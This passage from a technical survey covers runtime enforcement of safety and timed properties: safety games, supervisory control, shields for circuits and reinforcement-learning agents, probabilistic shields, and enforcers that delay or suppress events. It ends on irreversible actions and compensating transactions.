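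In a test with 39 policies, EnfGuard could express all of them, WhyEnf 17 and EnfPoly 7. EnfGuard enforced all but one in real time, at rates from 20 to about 14,000 events per second. On a formula that combines several GDPR rules, it handled 810 events per second, compared with 25 for WhyEnf. One log, from a phone-data project at Nokia, originally had about 100 events per second. EnfGuard enforced each of the project's 11 policies at at least 32 times that speed.

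These tests show that the tools can decide quickly enough for many systems. They give less evidence about the effects of intervening, because the later actions in a recorded log stay the same when an enforcer suppresses or adds an action. The WhyEnf test also assumed that the system and its communication with the enforcer added little delay.

### Inputs from the environment

Whether an enforcer can stop an action also depends on where the action comes from. A system produces its own outputs, but another party chooses when to send an input and what it contains. One solution is to put a second enforcer on the sender's side, but the sender is often inaccessible. Aceto and colleagues therefore study an enforcer that is attached only to the system and handles both directions. It has to treat inputs and outputs differently to produce the same visible effect.

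| Intended effect | On an output | On an input |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the action | suppress it | hide the port, and supply a default value if the system would otherwise get stuck |
| Enable an action that the system can't perform | insert it | accept the input and discard it |
| Change the action | replace its content or destination | replace its content or port before it reaches the system |

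Aceto and colleagues prove that disabling actions is enough to enforce every safety property in their logic. However, the logic can't restrict the values that an input carries. It can express a ban on a second request before the first reply, which the enforcer guarantees by hiding the port until the reply has gone out, but not a ban on requests that contain the number 7. An open port accepts whatever value the sender chooses. The enforcer can replace the 7 before the system reads it, but by then the sender has already sent it.

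## Intervening before the last action that can be stopped

An enforcer that intervenes only when the next action would violate the property can be too late, because it may be unable to stop that action. For example, an account has a balance of 5 units, which must never fall below 0. A program spends 1, 2 or 3 units at a time, and the enforcer can refuse any payment. The bank may also charge a 2-unit fee once, at any time, which the enforcer can observe but not stop.

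The table compares an enforcer that checks only the next action with one that allows for the fee.

| Attempted action | Enforcer that checks only the next action | Balance | Enforcer that allows for the fee | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spend 2 | lets it pass | 3 | lets it pass | 3 |
| spend 2 | lets it pass | 1 | refuses it | 3 |
| fee of 2 | can't intervene | −1 | can't intervene | 1 |
| spend 1 | refuses it | −1 | lets it pass | 0 |

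The second payment breaks no rule, since it would leave 1 unit in the account. But once it has gone through, the enforcer can no longer prevent the fee from overdrawing the account. Halting the program doesn't stop the fee, because the bank charges it.

### Enforcement as a game

We can work out when an enforcer has to intervene by treating enforcement as a game between the enforcer and its environment. The environment chooses everything the enforcer doesn't control, including what the program attempts, and it wins if the run ever violates the property. A state is *safe* if the enforcer can avoid violations forever from there, whatever the environment does.

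A state of the account consists of the balance and whether the fee is still outstanding. Let $F$ be the set of states that don't themselves violate the property. The following algorithm starts with $F$ and removes unsafe states in rounds:

$$W_0 = F, \qquad W_{i+1} = \{\, s \in W_i : \text{every only-observable action possible in } s \text{ leads to a state in } W_i \,\}.$$

Controllable actions don't appear in the condition because the enforcer can block all of them. The algorithm stops when a round removes nothing, which eventually happens if there are finitely many states. The remaining set $W$ is called a fixed point because another round would leave it unchanged.

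| Fee | Balances in $W_0$ | Balances in $W_1$ | Balances in $W_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| outstanding | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| already charged | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |

Round 1 removes the states where the fee is outstanding and the balance is 0 or 1, because the fee would reduce the balance to −2 or −1. Round 2 removes nothing, because the fee reduces a balance of 2 to 0 and no further fee can follow.

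The enforcer allows a payment if and only if it leads to a state in $W$. While the fee is outstanding, it allows any payment from a balance of 5, at most 2 units from 4, at most 1 unit from 3, and nothing from 2. Once the bank has charged the fee, the enforcer allows every payment that the balance covers.

$W$ contains exactly the safe states. From a state in $W$, the actions that the enforcer can't stop all lead to states in $W$, and the enforcer refuses any other action that would leave $W$, so the run stays in $W$. From a state removed in round $i$, the environment can force a violation within $i$ actions, because one of its actions leads either to a violation or to a state removed in an earlier round.

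Policy C (an `answer` within three ticks) takes more rounds. Suppose the enforcer can refuse requests but can't produce answers. Round 1 removes the state in which a request has been open for three ticks, because the next `tick` violates the policy. Round 2 removes the state with two ticks, and after four rounds no state with an open request remains. The enforcer must then refuse every `request`. If it could produce answers, all these states would be safe.

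### What the guarantee costs

A transparent enforcer must allow the two payments of 2 units if no fee arrives, since that run satisfies the property. But the fee could still arrive after the second payment, so no enforcer for the account can be both sound and transparent. Basin and colleagues require both, so the property is not enforceable under their definition.

The enforcer gives up transparency to stay sound. It enforces a stricter property, under which the balance never falls below 2 while the fee is outstanding and never below 0 afterwards. Only a payment can violate this property, and the enforcer controls payments, so the property is enforceable in Basin and colleagues' sense. It is also no stricter than necessary, because allowing any payment that the enforcer refuses would let the environment force a violation of the original property.

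Control engineers had studied this trade-off before Schneider's work on enforcement. Ramadge and Wonham (1989), in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, describe a plant, such as a factory, that generates events by itself. A supervisor can disable some events but not others, such as the breakdown of a machine. Let $L$ be the set of finite traces that the plant can generate, $K$ the set of acceptable ones, $\overline{K}$ the set of all their prefixes, and $O$ the set of events that the supervisor can't disable. Then $K$ is *controllable* if

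$$\overline{K}\,O \cap L \subseteq \overline{K}.$$

Controllability means that if the plant has behaved acceptably so far, only events that the supervisor can disable can make its behaviour unacceptable. For a nonempty set $K$ of traces from $L$, a supervisor that permits exactly $K$ exists if and only if $K$ is prefix-closed and controllable.

The set of acceptable traces for the account is not controllable, because the fee can follow the two payments. But any union of controllable sets is controllable, so every $K$ has a largest controllable subset, which Ramadge and Wonham call the minimally restrictive approximation to $K$. For the account, this subset contains the traces that keep 2 units in reserve until the bank charges the fee. If the bank could charge the fee any number of times, the subset would be empty, because three fees overdraw the account even if the program spends nothing.

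Their best-known example is a maze of five rooms with a cat and a mouse. Each door is one-way and admits only one of the animals, and the supervisor can close every door but one. The cat and the mouse must never be in the same room, and both must always be able to return to their starting rooms. The least restrictive solution needs only two states. If the cat leaves its room first, the supervisor shuts the mouse in. If the mouse leaves first, the supervisor shuts the cat in and lets the mouse into the three rooms it can return from.

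If the automata for $L$ and $K$ have $m$ and $n$ states, the computation takes at most $mn$ rounds, and the total time is polynomial in $m$ and $n$. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components in the plant, so it can help to compute a supervisor for each requirement separately. For prefix-closed requirements, running these supervisors together is exactly as permissive as running one supervisor for the conjunction. Requirements about completing tasks are harder to combine, because two supervisors that each leave the plant able to finish its tasks can together deadlock it.

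Safety games cover only safety properties. Büchi games can express response properties, because the enforcer wins if the run visits a chosen set of states infinitely often. *Runtime Enforcement Using Büchi Games* uses them for enforcers that buffer controllable actions, as GREP does, and computes the enforcers' decisions before the run to save time during it. It replaces transparency with a weaker condition called compliance, under which controllable actions keep their order but uncontrollable ones may overtake them.

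### Shields for circuits

An enforcer can't always refuse an action. A circuit has to produce an output in every clock cycle, so an enforcer can't halt it, hold outputs back or insert extra steps. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) built enforcers for this setting, which they call shields. A shield reads the circuit's inputs and outputs and can replace an output in the same cycle.

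In each round of the game, the environment chooses an input $x$ and the shield then chooses an output $y$. If $\delta(s,x,y)$ is the resulting state, the algorithm becomes

$$W_{i+1} = \{\, s \in W_i : \forall x \; \exists y : \; \delta(s,x,y) \in W_i \,\}.$$

A state is now kept only if the shield has a good response to every input, because the shield can no longer do nothing. In one of the examples, a wrong output leads to a state from which the next input alone determines whether a violation follows. The shield has to correct that output because it can't change the next input.

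Bloem and colleagues also want the shield to change as little as possible. Their main example is a traffic light at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The two roads must never have green at the same time, and green may not pass from one road to the other without a phase in which both have red. Suppose the farm road has green and the controller then gives green to both roads. The shield can leave the farm road green or turn both lights red. The outputs it should allow next depend on which of these two the controller should have produced, so the shield tracks both possibilities until later outputs rule one out.

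The shield may change the circuit's outputs for at most $k$ steps after an error. If a second error occurs during this recovery, the shield still enforces the rules but no longer limits its changes. For the traffic light, $k = 1$ was enough, and the tool produced a shield of 41 logic gates and 5 memory elements in a fraction of a second.

Solving a safety game takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions, but building the game can take a lot of computation. The bound on the time needed to construct these shields is exponential in the number of states of the automaton for the rules. If the rules are formulas in linear temporal logic, *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (2022) gives a doubly exponential complexity for constructing the game.

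### Shields for learning agents

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, so the agent will try harmful actions unless something stops it. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, use a shield to prevent this during and after training. They compute the shield from a safety property and an abstraction of the environment, a simplified model that must include everything the real environment can do.

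For example, a water tank that holds 100 litres must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre per second flows out. When the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres per second flow in. After each change, the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because 6 litres could flow in before the valve may close again. When the tank is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because up to 3 litres could flow out before a closed valve may open again. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

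A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces unsafe choices, so it also works with an agent whose training is finished. The agent may then never learn to avoid unsafe actions, in which case the shield has to stay in place.

The agent can also rank several actions and let the shield take the highest-ranked safe one. In one test, a robot had to visit places on a grid without hitting a moving opponent. Only the version that ranked three actions and had no penalty for corrections found the best path. In a driving simulation, the shielded agent never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training.

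If the agent doesn't rank its actions, Alshiekh and colleagues' method substitutes an arbitrary safe action, which may be a poor one. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) choose among the safe actions by simulating what follows each one. In their grid worlds, even a short simulation could be enough to find the best path.

### When the model is wrong

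The main objection to shields is that their guarantee holds only if the environment behaves as the model allows. If the bank can charge two fees but the model includes only one, the enforcer allows a balance of 2 at the start, and the second fee overdraws the account. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, when the environment does something that the abstraction excludes, the game counts as won and the shield has no further obligations. A real shield could raise an alarm at that point, but the damage may already have happened.

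Alshiekh and colleagues reply that some model is unavoidable if the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment. But some properties don't need one. Policy A (no `send` after a `read`) can be violated only by a `send`, so an enforcer that controls every `send` needs no predictions. An enforcer needs a model when an action outside its control can complete the violation.

The model can also include events that can't happen, as long as it covers all those that can. The extra events only shrink the set of states the enforcer treats as safe. If the fee is 2 units but the model allows up to 3, the enforcer holds 1 more unit in reserve than it needs and remains sound. But if the model allows unlimited fees, no state counts as safe.

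When the environment is a program, a tool can extract the model from it. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for a family of grid worlds, including one in which an adversary chases the agent. The shield guards against the adversary's worst-case behavior, so the agent doesn't have to learn by trial and error to avoid the adversary. Most physical environments have no such program, so someone has to build the model by hand or estimate it from data.

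### Limits on risk instead of certainty

In many environments the worst case is always possible but very unlikely. A robot on a slippery floor might slip at any step, so a shield that guards against every possible slip might forbid all movement. Probabilistic shields limit the risk instead. They use a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action.

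The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) allows an action if the agent could then stay safe for the next $h$ steps with probability at least $1-\theta$. By default, $h$ is 100 and $\theta$ is 5 percent. If no action qualifies, the shield allows those whose probability of safety is within 1 percentage point of the highest.

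The horizon $h$ matters because danger can lie further ahead. In the "crossroads" environment, the agent chooses once between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, then follows it for 100 steps. In the "gravity" environment, it earns rewards near a gravity well that may drag it in. The table shows the trained policies' average results.

| Horizon | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
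|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

At the crossroads, a horizon of 75 steps was no better than one of 6, because the shield allowed the risky road in both cases. Using a finite horizon is like stopping the fixed-point algorithm early, which leaves some unsafe states in the set treated as safe. But in the gravity environment, the agent lost nearly all its reward when the shield looked further ahead.

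The 5 percent limit also doesn't bound the risk of a whole run, because the shield applies it separately at each step without counting the risks already taken. In a test on avoiding aircraft collisions, often no action met the limit, and about 8 percent of episodes were unsafe.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) limits the probability of a violation over the whole run by giving the agent a risk budget. With each action, the agent assigns a budget to every possible next state, and the average of these budgets, weighted by probability, may not exceed the current budget. For example, with a budget of 5 percent and two equally likely outcomes, the agent could assign 10 percent to one outcome and nothing to the other, provided the second outcome carries no unavoidable risk.

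### Shields from learned models

Both groups estimate the transition probabilities from data. A single estimate for each probability can be too optimistic, so they also use intervals. Suppose the risk limit is 20 percent and an action's estimated risk is between 10 and 30 percent. A robust shield uses 30 percent and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses 10 percent and allows it.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their robust shield keeps the risk of the whole run within the limit if the true probabilities lie within the intervals. They chose intervals that contain the true probabilities with 95 percent confidence. They tested the shield in two versions of each of three environments, including a Pac-Man game, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. Shields based on single estimates of the probabilities often missed the required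 level of safety with small and medium samples. The robust shields met it, though they earned less reward when data were scarce. With too few samples, no robust shield could satisfy the limit. The safety rates come from only 15 evaluation episodes per run and three runs per setting, so the proof is stronger evidence for the guarantee than the measurements.

These samples came from a simulator, where trying a dangerous action does no harm. Brorholt and colleagues instead learn the model while the agent acts, and by default recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes. A cautious shield then blocks the actions that would show whether its caution is justified, so they let the agent pick a random action in 5 percent of steps, including actions the shield forbids. This improves the model but gives up strict enforcement during training. Caution also didn't always make the final policy safer. In the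 aircraft test, the robust shield kept the agent on a familiar route because less explored and possibly safer routes looked riskier.

Other methods don't use an explicit model of the environment. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, train a critic, a learned function that estimates the probability that a whole sequence of steps will end safely. Training in a simulated city was considerably safer than with a shield that checks single steps, and the agent performed its task equally well. Safety then depends on the critic instead of a model. *ProSh* (2025) proves a safety guarantee for a related method, but the guarantee depends on how accurate the critic is, and the theory covers only environments without randomness.

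More data can't fully answer the objection about models, because a model learned from samples can miss rare events. Suppose the bank has a 1 in 10,000 chance of charging its fee at each step. A sample of 1,000 steps then has about a 90 percent chance of containing no fee. An enforcer that treats unobserved events as impossible would allow the payment that takes the balance from 3 to 1. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that even their intervals can't prove that a transition never occurs. They therefore assume either that the possible transitions are already known or that each has at least a known minimum probability. Brorholt and colleagues also make the first assumption. For the bank's fee, an assumed minimum of 1 in 1,000 would be wrong, and the mistake would probably not be detectable from the samples alone.

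## Enforcing timing requirements by delaying and suppressing events

Some actions break a rule only because they come too early. If a server accepts at most one request every five seconds, a request that comes two seconds after the previous one is acceptable three seconds later. An enforcer between the sender and the server can hold the request until then instead of refusing it or halting the sender. An edit automaton also holds actions back, but it releases them only when a later action makes the whole trace valid, whereas an enforcer of a timing rule can release them once enough time has passed.

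An untimed trace is the same whether its actions take effect promptly or late, but every delay changes a timed trace. A delay that satisfies one timing requirement can therefore violate another.

### Timed traces and timed automata

A timed trace pairs each action with the time it occurs, as in `(1, send) (2, send) (3, send)`. Times are real numbers that never decrease along the trace. The model has no `tick` action, so a trace changes only when the system acts. A property can express a deadline, such as the one in policy C, by making a trace invalid while a request is open.

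A timed automaton is a finite automaton with clocks that all advance at the same rate. Each transition can have a guard, which is a condition on the clocks, and can reset some of the clocks to zero. The rule that sends must be at least 5 time units apart needs one clock $x$ and two accepting states:

- In "nothing sent", a `send` is always allowed. It resets $x$ and leads to "something sent".
- In "something sent", a `send` is allowed if $x \ge 5$, and it resets $x$ again.
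- A `send` at any other time leads to a rejecting state with no way out.

We can also forbid sends after time 10 by adding a second clock $y$ that never resets and requiring $y \le 10$ for every `send`.

### The conditions on a delaying enforcer

Pinisetty, Falcone and colleagues (2012), in *Runtime Enforcement of Timed Properties*, built enforcers that delay actions to enforce timed safety and co-safety properties. Co-safety corresponds to the guarantee class and requires something good to happen within finite time. Pinisetty, Falcone and colleagues (2014), in *Runtime Enforcement of Timed Properties Revisited*, extended the method to every property that a timed automaton can define. Their enforcer can delay actions but can't drop, add or reorder them. They left out suppression and insertion because these require more computation and delay is enough in many applications.

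Let $\mathrm{obs}(\sigma,t)$ be the part of the attempted trace $\sigma$ that has arrived by time $t$, and let $E(\sigma,t)$ be what the enforcer has released by then. The enforcer has to meet the following conditions for all $\sigma$ and $t$:

- It can't revise its output or act in advance. If $t \le t'$, then $E(\sigma,t)$ is a prefix of $E(\sigma,t')$, and the last action in $E(\sigma,t)$ occurs no later than $t$.
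- It is sound, which here means that any nonempty output satisfies the property $P$ sooner or later: $E(\sigma,t) \ne \varepsilon \Rightarrow \exists t' \ge t : E(\sigma,t') \in P$.
- It is transparent, which here means that the output is a delayed prefix of the input: $E(\sigma,t) \preceq_d \mathrm{obs}(\sigma,t)$.

The relation $\tau \preceq_d \sigma$ holds if the actions of $\tau$ are the first actions of $\sigma$, in the same order, and no gap between consecutive actions is shorter in $\tau$ than in $\sigma$. The time before the first action counts as a gap too.

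Soundness and transparency are both weaker here than in their usual definitions. A sound enforcer may release an action that violates the property by itself if it already holds the actions that will complete the trace. If the enforcer crashes before releasing the rest, the violation stands. Transparency no longer requires valid traces to pass unchanged, and even an enforcer that never releases anything is transparent.

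Pinisetty and colleagues therefore add an optimality condition, which requires the enforcer to release actions as soon as it can. For safety properties, the output at each moment must contain as many actions as possible, given what the enforcer has already released. For other properties, each newly completed stretch of output must finish as early as possible. This second requirement constrains only nonempty outputs, so an enforcer that releases nothing still satisfies it. The algorithm's own rule for releasing actions prevents this.

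Comparing gaps instead of absolute times prevents the enforcer from shortening a gap to make up for an earlier delay. Suppose sends arrive at times 1, 2 and 12 and must be at least 5 units apart. The second leaves at 6. The third arrived 10 units after the second, so it must wait until 16, although the spacing rule would have allowed it to leave at 12. *Predictive runtime enforcement* compares absolute times, so its enforcer may shorten gaps as long as no action leaves before it arrives.

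### Storing actions and finding release times

The algorithm of Pinisetty and colleagues keeps a waiting list of actions without release times and a queue of actions with them. Each arrival triggers these steps:

1. The enforcer adds the new action to the waiting list.
2. It searches for release times for the whole list. They must preserve the order, shorten no gap, lie in the present or future, and bring the automaton to an accepting state.
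3. If such times exist, the enforcer chooses those that finish the list earliest. It then moves the actions to the queue and empties the waiting list.
4. If no such times exist, the actions stay on the waiting list until the next arrival.

A second process runs in parallel and releases each queued action at its chosen time.

For a safety property, the enforcer can decide what to do with each action when it arrives, because every prefix of the output has to be valid. An example is the three sends that arrive at times 1, 2 and 3 but must be at least 5 units apart.

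| Arrival | Earliest time the spacing rule allows | Spacing rule only | No sends after time 10 either |
|---|---|---|---|
| `send` at 1 | 1 | leaves at 1 | leaves at 1 |
| `send` at 2 | 6 | leaves at 6 | leaves at 6 |
| `send` at 3 | 11 | leaves at 11 | can't leave |

Other properties may require the enforcer to wait for a later action. In one of Pinisetty and colleagues' examples, grants and releases of a resource must alternate, starting with a grant, and each release must come 15 to 20 time units after its grant.

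| Time | Arrival | Waiting list afterwards | Output at this time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | `grant` | `grant` | nothing |
| 13 | `release` | empty | `grant` |
| 16 | `grant` | `grant` | nothing |
| 21 | `grant` | `grant grant` | nothing |
| 28 | – | `grant grant` | `release` |

At time 13 the enforcer has a complete pair, but the two actions arrived only 10 units apart. It outputs the `grant` immediately and schedules the `release` for time 28, the earliest time that respects the minimum gap of 15. Until then, the output is incomplete and therefore invalid. After two consecutive grants arrive at times 16 and 21, no later action can make the waiting list valid, so the enforcer outputs nothing after the scheduled `release`.

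The search minimises the delay of the current list without considering actions that may arrive later, so an early decision can rule out a better schedule for them. Pinisetty and colleagues accept this because the enforcer has no information about future actions and would otherwise have to wait longer.

### Suppressing what no delay can repair

Together, the two sending rules require the third `send` to leave no earlier than time 11 and no later than time 10, so an enforcer that can only delay events must hold it forever to keep the output valid. Because the output has to be a delayed prefix of the input, the enforcer can't skip the `send` and must also hold every later event, including a harmless `routine` that arrives at time 12.

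The enforcers in *Runtime Enforcement of Regular Timed Properties by Suppressing and Delaying Events* can also drop an action when no delay is appropriate, which can allow longer runs. Such an enforcer drops the third `send` and lets the `routine` through. In the resource example, it can drop the second consecutive grant and still pair the first with a later `release`.

Suppression isn't necessary for soundness. If a timed safety property accepts the empty trace, delay alone is enough to make every output valid and leave valid traces unchanged, because the enforcer can release each action of a valid trace as soon as it arrives. Suppression affects what happens after an action that the enforcer can't schedule.

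| Requirement | Delay only | Delay and suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Sends at least 5 units apart | every action eventually leaves | no suppression needed |
| No `send` after time 10 | blocks everything from the first late `send` on | drops only the late sends |
| Policy A: no `send` after a `read` | blocks everything from the first forbidden `send` on | drops only the forbidden sends |
| Grants and releases alternate, 15 to 20 units apart | blocks everything after two grants in a row | drops the second grant |

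An enforcer may also have to drop actions because it runs out of memory. Shankar, Pinisetty and Jéron (2023), in *Bounded-Memory Runtime Enforcement of Timed Properties*, study enforcers with a fixed buffer size. When the buffer is full, the enforcer should choose what to discard so that its later behaviour stays close to that of an enforcer with unlimited memory. This choice is harder in a timed setting because the passing of time also affects which of the remaining actions can still satisfy the property. Shankar and colleagues implemented their method in Python and found the extra running time reasonable.

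### When waiting uses up the time allowed

An edit automaton can enforce "every request is followed by a grant" by holding each `request` until the `grant` arrives. Time limits can make this impossible. Another requirement from Pinisetty and colleagues allows at most 5 time units before the `request` and at most 10 before the `grant`, with the count restarting after each `grant`.

Suppose the `request` arrives at time 3 and the `grant` at time 7. This trace is valid, but the enforcer can't reproduce it. If it releases the `request` at time 3, the `grant` may never come, and the output would then be invalid. If it waits for the `grant`, it can't release the `request` before time 7, which is 2 units too late. The enforcer of Pinisetty and colleagues waits, so it outputs nothing for the rest of the run.

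They call such properties non-enforceable, although their enforcer remains sound for them and can even handle some traces correctly. If the `request` arrives at time 3 and the `grant` at time 4, the enforcer can release them at times 4 and 5. Shortening gaps wouldn't help with the first trace, because the `grant` arrives only after the limit for the `request` has passed. Suppression doesn't help either, since the output needs a `request` by time 5 and the enforcer still has to decide before the `grant` arrives whether to release one.

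The alternation rule for grants and releases avoids this problem because it sets no time limit for the first `grant`, so the enforcer can delay it as long as necessary. Even so, the enforcer alters valid traces. If a `grant` arrives at time 3 and its `release` at time 18, the enforcer outputs them at 18 and 33. The timed equivalent of precise enforcement requires valid traces to keep their exact times. As in the untimed case, this requirement limits the enforcer to safety properties if any sequence of actions is possible.

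Pinisetty and colleagues did not determine exactly which timed properties are enforceable. They expect several notions of enforceability, some depending on the enforcer's powers and one only on the physical limits of time. When some events cannot be delayed, whether a property is enforceable can also depend on the point in the run. *Optimal Enforcement of (Timed) Properties with Uncontrollable Events* associates runs with dates from which the property is enforceable.

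### Using knowledge of the system to release actions sooner

An enforcer doesn't have to wait for a good event that is certain to come. *Predictive runtime enforcement* assumes that the enforcer has a model of the system, given as the set $M$ of traces that the system can produce. In the untimed version, the enforcer must release everything it has received, $\sigma$, if every possible completion of $\sigma$ satisfies the property at the present point or a later one:

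$$\bigl(\forall \rho : \; \sigma\rho \in M \Rightarrow \exists i : \; \sigma\,\rho_{\le i} \in P \bigr) \;\Rightarrow\; E(\sigma) = \sigma .$$

Prediction can also prevent deadlock. Suppose one program sends a `request` and another sends an `answer` only after receiving it. An ordinary enforcer for policy B (every `request` eventually gets an `answer`) holds the request, so the second program never answers. If, according to the model, the second program always answers the requests it receives, a predictive enforcer can let the request pass immediately.

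Before the run, the enforcer combines an automaton for the model with one for the property. For each pair of states, it computes whether the system could still avoid satisfying the property and stores the result in a table. During the run, it looks up the answer in constant time per action. The number of table entries can reach the product of the two automata's state counts. *Predictive runtime enforcement* also includes proofs of the untimed results, written in the proof assistant Isabelle.

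Prediction can help even more when a property includes timing requirements. In one example, a process must acquire a resource within 10 units, use it within the next 10, and release it no sooner than 10 units after acquiring it. The table gives the times of four actions: acquire, use, use again and release. Each row assumes a different model that makes prediction possible.

| Arrival times | Output times without a model | Output times with a model |
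|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 2.4, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 13 | 1, 2, 2.4, 11 |
| 0, 2, 2.4, 10 | 10, 10, 10, 20 | 0, 2, 2.4, 10 |
| 2.4, 6, 7, 13 | nothing | 2.4, 6, 7, 13 |

The trace in the last row is valid, but the enforcer without a model can determine this only at time 13. By then it can no longer output anything, because the process had to acquire the resource by time 10. With a model that guarantees the remaining actions, the enforcer outputs each action as it arrives. In the first row, even the predictive enforcer has to delay the last action, because the process tries to release the resource too soon.

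The guarantee now depends on the model being accurate. If the second program in the request example fails to answer, the enforcer can't recall the request that has already gone out. An enforcer for an untimed safety property avoids this weakness and gains nothing from prediction, because it can decide about every action when the action arrives.

The timed version also lacks an algorithm. To apply its definition, the enforcer would need a finite description of every delayed version of everything the system might still do. The construction in *Predictive runtime enforcement* uses a queue of unlimited length, so the enforcer in the timed example exists only as a mathematical function.

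### Measured overhead

The theory assumes that the enforcer computes instantly. This assumption matters more for timed properties than for untimed ones, because a slow enforcer delays actions and can cause the violations it should prevent. Pinisetty and colleagues tested the assumption with TiPEX, a Python tool that *On the Runtime Enforcement of Timed Properties* later presented in a tutorial. They measured the most time-consuming step, the search for release times, on randomly generated traces.

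For safety properties, such as a limit on the number of actions in a given period, the search took between 0.8 and 0.9 milliseconds per action. The time per action was about the same for traces of 90,000 actions as for traces of 10,000, because the enforcer only has to examine the next step from the current state. If the property's time limits are above 0.1 seconds, a millisecond of computation delays an action by less than 1 percent of the limit.

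For co-safety properties, the time grew with the length of the trace because the tool searched again from the beginning at every action. Pinisetty and colleagues chose traces that became acceptable only at the last action.

| Actions in the trace | Average time per action | Time for the last action |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 s | 0.08 s |
| 500 | 0.16 s | 0.37 s |
| 900 | 0.29 s | 0.68 s |

For a trace of 900 actions, the time limit would have to be about 70 seconds for the last search to take no more than 1 percent of it. Assuming instant computation was therefore realistic for the safety properties but not for long co-safety traces with short deadlines. A faster programming language would reduce the computation times, but they would still grow with the length of the trace. The tests did not cover properties outside these two classes, such as the alternation of grants and releases.

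### Physical systems between clock ticks

In a vehicle or an industrial plant, whether an action is acceptable often depends on a quantity such as distance as well as the time since an earlier action. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* uses hybrid automata for such requirements, which extend timed automata with continuously changing variables that need not change at a clock's constant rate. An earlier discrete-time approach observes events only at clock ticks and must edit each one within the same tick. With a hybrid automaton, the enforcer can delay or insert an action at any moment between ticks.

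In an example with a distance requirement, the enforcer holds back an action at time 1 and outputs a placeholder event. It releases the action at time 1.29, and the automaton then enters its acceleration mode. Commands to accelerate at times 2 and 3 pass unchanged because the distance is still greater than 100. A tick-based enforcer couldn't have released the action at 1.29, because it has to decide how to handle each event within that event's tick.

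### When a late action has a different effect

Pinisetty and colleagues assume that delaying an action doesn't affect what the sender does next. They consider this assumption reasonable in many applications, such as a firewall that spaces out requests to protect a server from overload. A request for a web page usually means the same thing a few seconds later, and the sender notices only that the server is slower.

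The assumption fails if the sender reacts to the delay. A program that repeats a request when it gets no reply within 3 time units will send more requests the longer the enforcer holds the first one. Each repetition joins the queue and delays the events behind it.

Even with a sender that doesn't react, delays can grow without limit. If a `send` arrives at every time unit and sends must be 5 units apart, the $n$-th leaves at time $5n-4$. The 100th leaves 396 units late, at time 496. The enforcer is sound, transparent and optimal, but a sensor reading or a price quotation would be useless by then.

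The spacing rule can't exclude such delays, because it applies only to the output, which doesn't record when each action arrived. Pinisetty and colleagues note that the enforcer's choice of delays can be adapted to a given bound. With a maximum delay of 4 units, an enforcer that can also suppress events would let through the sends that arrive at times 1, 2, 7, 12 and so on, and drop the rest. The receiver would still get one message every 5 units, and none would be more than 4 units old. This is probably better than delivering every message late if the messages are sensor readings, but it would be worse for payment orders, since most of them would be lost.

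Preserving the order of actions can also change their effect. Suppose the third message is waiting in the enforcer's queue until time 11, and the user sends a `cancel` at time 4 to withdraw it. The enforcer could still have stopped the message at time 4, but because it preserves order, it holds the `cancel` until after it has sent the message.

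## Irreversible actions and the limits of detection

An enforcer that delays messages can still stop one while it waits in the queue. Once the message has gone out, no mechanism can recall it. An action is irreversible if no later action can remove its effects. For such actions, a short argument suggests that monitoring is not enough:

1. A monitor reports a violation when the violating action takes effect, or later.
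2. A response to the report can repair the damage only if it removes the action's effects.
3. Nothing can remove some effects, such as a stranger's knowledge of a secret.
4. For actions with such effects, a mechanism therefore has to check the action before it takes effect.

The argument concerns only the damage already done. A late alarm can still prevent further violations.

Irreversibility also differs from the finality of a safety violation. If a policy forbids deleting customer records, the trace `delete restore` violates it permanently, even though the records are back. An operator who cares only about having the records can choose a weaker policy, a response property that requires every `delete` to be followed by a later `restore`. Someone with a backup can satisfy this policy by restoring the records after an alarm. A policy about secrets has no such weaker version, because no action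 can make a leaked secret secret again.

### Warnings before the violation

A monitor can warn of a possible violation before it happens. Under policy A (no `send` after a `read`), it could raise an alarm at the `read` so that someone can block the `send`. But the monitor and that person then together form an enforcer, which works only if the person acts before the system attempts the `send`.

A warning is also less certain than a verdict because, as Schneider notes, an execution monitor can't predict the target's next steps. Many programs that read a file never send anything, so a monitor that warns at every `read` raises mostly false alarms. If it waits for clearer signs, it leaves less time to respond. Early warnings are therefore most useful for violations that need long and visible preparation, and less useful for those that a program can commit with a single command, such as deleting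 a database.

### Undoing, offsetting and paying for damage

Sometimes a later action can offset an effect without restoring the earlier state. For example, a shop that charges a customer twice can refund one payment. Database engineers call such a correction a compensating transaction. It works well if it arrives before anyone relies on the error. Suppose an agent writes a wrong price into a database, and another program reads it and emails an offer to 500 customers. Restoring the old price doesn't recall the emails.

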